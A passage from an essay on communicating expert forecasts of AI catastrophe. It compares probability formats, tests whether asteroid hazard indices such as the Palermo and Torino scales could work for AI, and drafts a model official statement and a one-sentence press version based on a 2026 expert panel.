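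IAWN also decided in advance when it would issue another notice. At a meeting on 4 February, it agreed to do so if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see (IAWN, 2025). The probability fell below 1%, and IAWN gave the all-clear in its notice of 24 February. People therefore did not have to wonder whether the network was silent because nothing had changed or because it had lost interest, as they might with IMD's AI clock.

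### One AI forecast in five formats

The same formats can express the expert panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The yearly rates assume a constant risk over the 4, 24 and 74 years from 2026. For example, a 10% risk by 2100 gives a yearly rate of 1 − 0.9^(1/74) = 0.14%. The American column uses the seven terms of Directive 203, and the last column uses the narrowest IPCC term that fits.

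| AI progress and deadline | Percentage | Odds | Average per year | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 | 0.02% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Slow, by 2050 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.04% | Almost no chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Slow, by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 0.03% | Almost no chance | Extremely unlikely |
| Rapid, by 2030 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.25% | Almost no chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
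| Rapid, by 2050 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 0.21% | Almost no chance *or* very unlikely | Extremely unlikely |
| Rapid, by 2100 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 0.14% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The words don't convey the panel's most useful result, which is that the median risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high if AI progress is rapid (1%) as if it is slow (0.08%). Both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. The American scale has no term for 0.08%, because its lowest band starts at 1%. An analyst who rounded it up to "almost no chance" would again use the same words for both.

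The verbal scales also account only for likelihood, not severity. "Almost no chance" fairly describes a 1% chance of rain, but it's a strange way to describe a 1% chance that more than 800 million people die within a few years. By comparison, IAWN uses a 1% chance of impact as its threshold for warning the world's governments about an asteroid 10 metres wide.

A forecast of "10% by 2100" sounds negligible when written as "0.14% a year". The yearly rate also hides the higher risk in the early years that the panel's figures for rapid progress imply. It is useful for comparing forecasts with different deadlines, but a poor choice for a headline. Odds of 1 in 10 are easy to read, but readers comparing "1 in 1,250" with "1 in 100" may make the common mistake of taking the larger number for the larger risk.

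That leaves the percentage as the best single format. It keeps the twelvefold difference, and readers can compare two percentages without looking anything up.

### Trying to build an AI index

Someone could try applying the Palermo formula for asteroids to AI. The panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 gives *p* = 0.1 and *T* = 74. The formula also requires *f*, the yearly frequency of comparable catastrophes. Astronomers can estimate *f* from craters and surveys of the sky. For AI, there are several candidates for *f*, and they give very different results.

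| Choice of background | Yearly rate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophes on this scale so far | 0 | Undefined |
| Asteroid impacts large enough for a global catastrophe | 0.00015% | +3.0 |
| One catastrophe in 1,000 years, if the Black Death is the only case | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| The panel's forecast for all causes other than AI | About 0.07% | +0.3 |
| Sandberg's method, applied to 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe | 1.4% | −1.0 |

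The first choice of background requires dividing by zero. With the others, the same forecast ranges from a tenth of the background to about 900 times it. Replacing the panel's 10% with its 2% for slow progress would lower every index by only 0.7, so the index depends far more on the choice of background than on the experts' views about AI.

The panel's forecast for other causes is probably the most sensible comparison, since it concerns the same event and the same century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributes 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those shares correspond to indices of about +0.3 and −0.4. But the denominator would then be another set of opinions, so the index would compare two guesses in a format that people associate with astronomical measurement. "Two thirds of the risk comes from AI, in the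 median expert's view" is clearer and shows that the figure is an opinion.

The event is also harder to define for AI than for an asteroid. An asteroid has one energy, even if astronomers know it only roughly, and 2024 YR4 could have hit Earth in 2032 only on a known day, whereas AI could cause harm of any size on any date. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 5% chance, under rapid progress, of one that kills a tenth of humanity. An index would have to use one of these estimates or blend them, and the choice would determine whether AI looked like a likely but limited harm or an improbable disaster. A scale based on deaths might also leave out permanent loss of human control, which many people fear most, because it could happen without killing anyone.

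Measurements settled the question of 2024 YR4, and agreeing on an event and background would not supply them for AI. At least 63 observatories and other instruments produced more than 500 observations. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger and larger telescopes took over as the asteroid faded, and how the largest made the observations that ruled out an impact. Because gravity links an asteroid's measured positions to its future ones, three centres working separately could calculate similar impact probabilities from the observations. At the peak, they gave 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

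Laboratories produce plenty of measurements of AI systems, but no law connects a test score to the chance of a catastrophe in 2060. Two experts can see the same result and disagree about what it means for the risk. One raises their estimate because the model is more capable, while the other lowers theirs because the testers caught the problem. Companies and governments may also react to a forecast, which an asteroid can't do, so a warning that led them to prevent a catastrophe would look wrong afterwards.

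A government could create a cruder index, modelled on the Torino scale, by publishing a grid of probabilities and death tolls and assigning each cell a level. The level would at least follow a rule. But a reader who already has the probability and the death toll learns nothing more from "level 6", and the public might mistake the level for a measurement. For now, the parts of the asteroid system worth copying are those that accompany the index: a defined event, a published number, a named source and a list of what would trigger the next announcement.

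### A full statement

Using the panel's figures, a government office or a research institute could write:

> If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, there is a small probability (about 10%) that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the probability is about 2%. Both figures are medians from the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The range from 2% to 10% reflects the pace of AI progress, not how far the experts disagree. Confidence in both figures is low, because AI has never caused such a catastrophe and no forecaster has a record of predicting one. By the end of 2030 it should be clear which figure is closer to our situation. A smaller AI disaster before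 then would also be a reason to revise both figures down if governments respond with effective controls, or up if they do not.

The statement specifies a death toll of a tenth of humanity because "catastrophe" alone can mean anything from an expensive cyberattack to extinction, and because survivors could check whether that threshold had been reached. The deadline and the condition are in the same sentence as the number because people quote single sentences. Within days of the September 2026 posts, reporters had both shortened and lengthened the deadlines in them.

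Two conditional figures are better than one overall figure, because an overall figure would require a probability of rapid progress, which the panel hasn't supplied. Officials can also monitor the pace of progress to see which figure applies, though the difference between the two isn't an estimate of how much deliberately slowing AI would change the risk.

The word is the most debatable choice. "A small probability" keeps readers' attention on the catastrophe, which "very unlikely", the official American term for 10%, would not. But plenty of people would object to calling a one-in-ten chance of this disaster "small". An author who shares that objection can delete the word and lose very little, because the experiment with the fictional intelligence report suggests that readers get the likelihood mainly from the number in brackets.

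The 2–10% range is the weakest part of the statement. The institute's summary gives only medians, and two medians can't show whether most experts are close to 10% or split between 0.1% and 50%. The statement would be much better if it also gave the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers. Until then, it's better to explain what the 2–10% range leaves out, so that readers don't mistake it for the limits of expert opinion.

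The statement keeps confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, as the American rules require for intelligence reports, so that nobody reads "low confidence" as "low probability". An IPCC author team would give no likelihood with so little confidence, which is a good rule for a panel announcing its own findings. This statement reports the forecast of a named group, and it includes the sentence about confidence so that readers don't treat the number as a measurement. If the number were left out, officials would use whichever percentage they last saw in the news.

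The last paragraph follows IAWN's example, though less precisely. IAWN could name thresholds of 1% and 10% because it knew that new observations would move the estimate towards an answer. An author writing about AI can only name events that should change the estimate and say whether each should raise or lower it. Even this would let readers notice if a disaster happened and the estimate didn't change.

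### One sentence for the press

Few newspapers would print all four paragraphs. A version they might print is:

> In a 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at roughly 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and 2% if it advances slowly.

It has no likelihood word, because the numbers already give the likelihood and "small" would start an argument about tone. It also omits the five-year limit on the deaths, the survey dates and the list of things that would change the estimate. Those details matter to anyone scoring the forecast, who can look them up. The most serious omission is the confidence level, which "roughly" conveys poorly. If an editor allows a second sentence, it should be "Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this."

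A headline writer may still cut the sentence to "10% chance AI kills a tenth of humanity". Putting the 2% immediately after the 10% makes that harder to do by accident, though it can't stop someone who wants the bigger number. In January 2025, ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Spokespeople could do the same in interviews with 10% and 90%, but they should give both numbers, because 90% alone would sound like reassurance.

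Neither version includes a symbol, but either could appear below one. When 2024 YR4 reached level 3, coloured banners appeared on the astronomers' websites, and anyone who clicked through could find the probability and date of impact. The *Bulletin* or IMD could likewise print a similar statement below its clock. The clock would still attract press coverage, and interested readers could find the estimated likelihood of the catastrophe below it.
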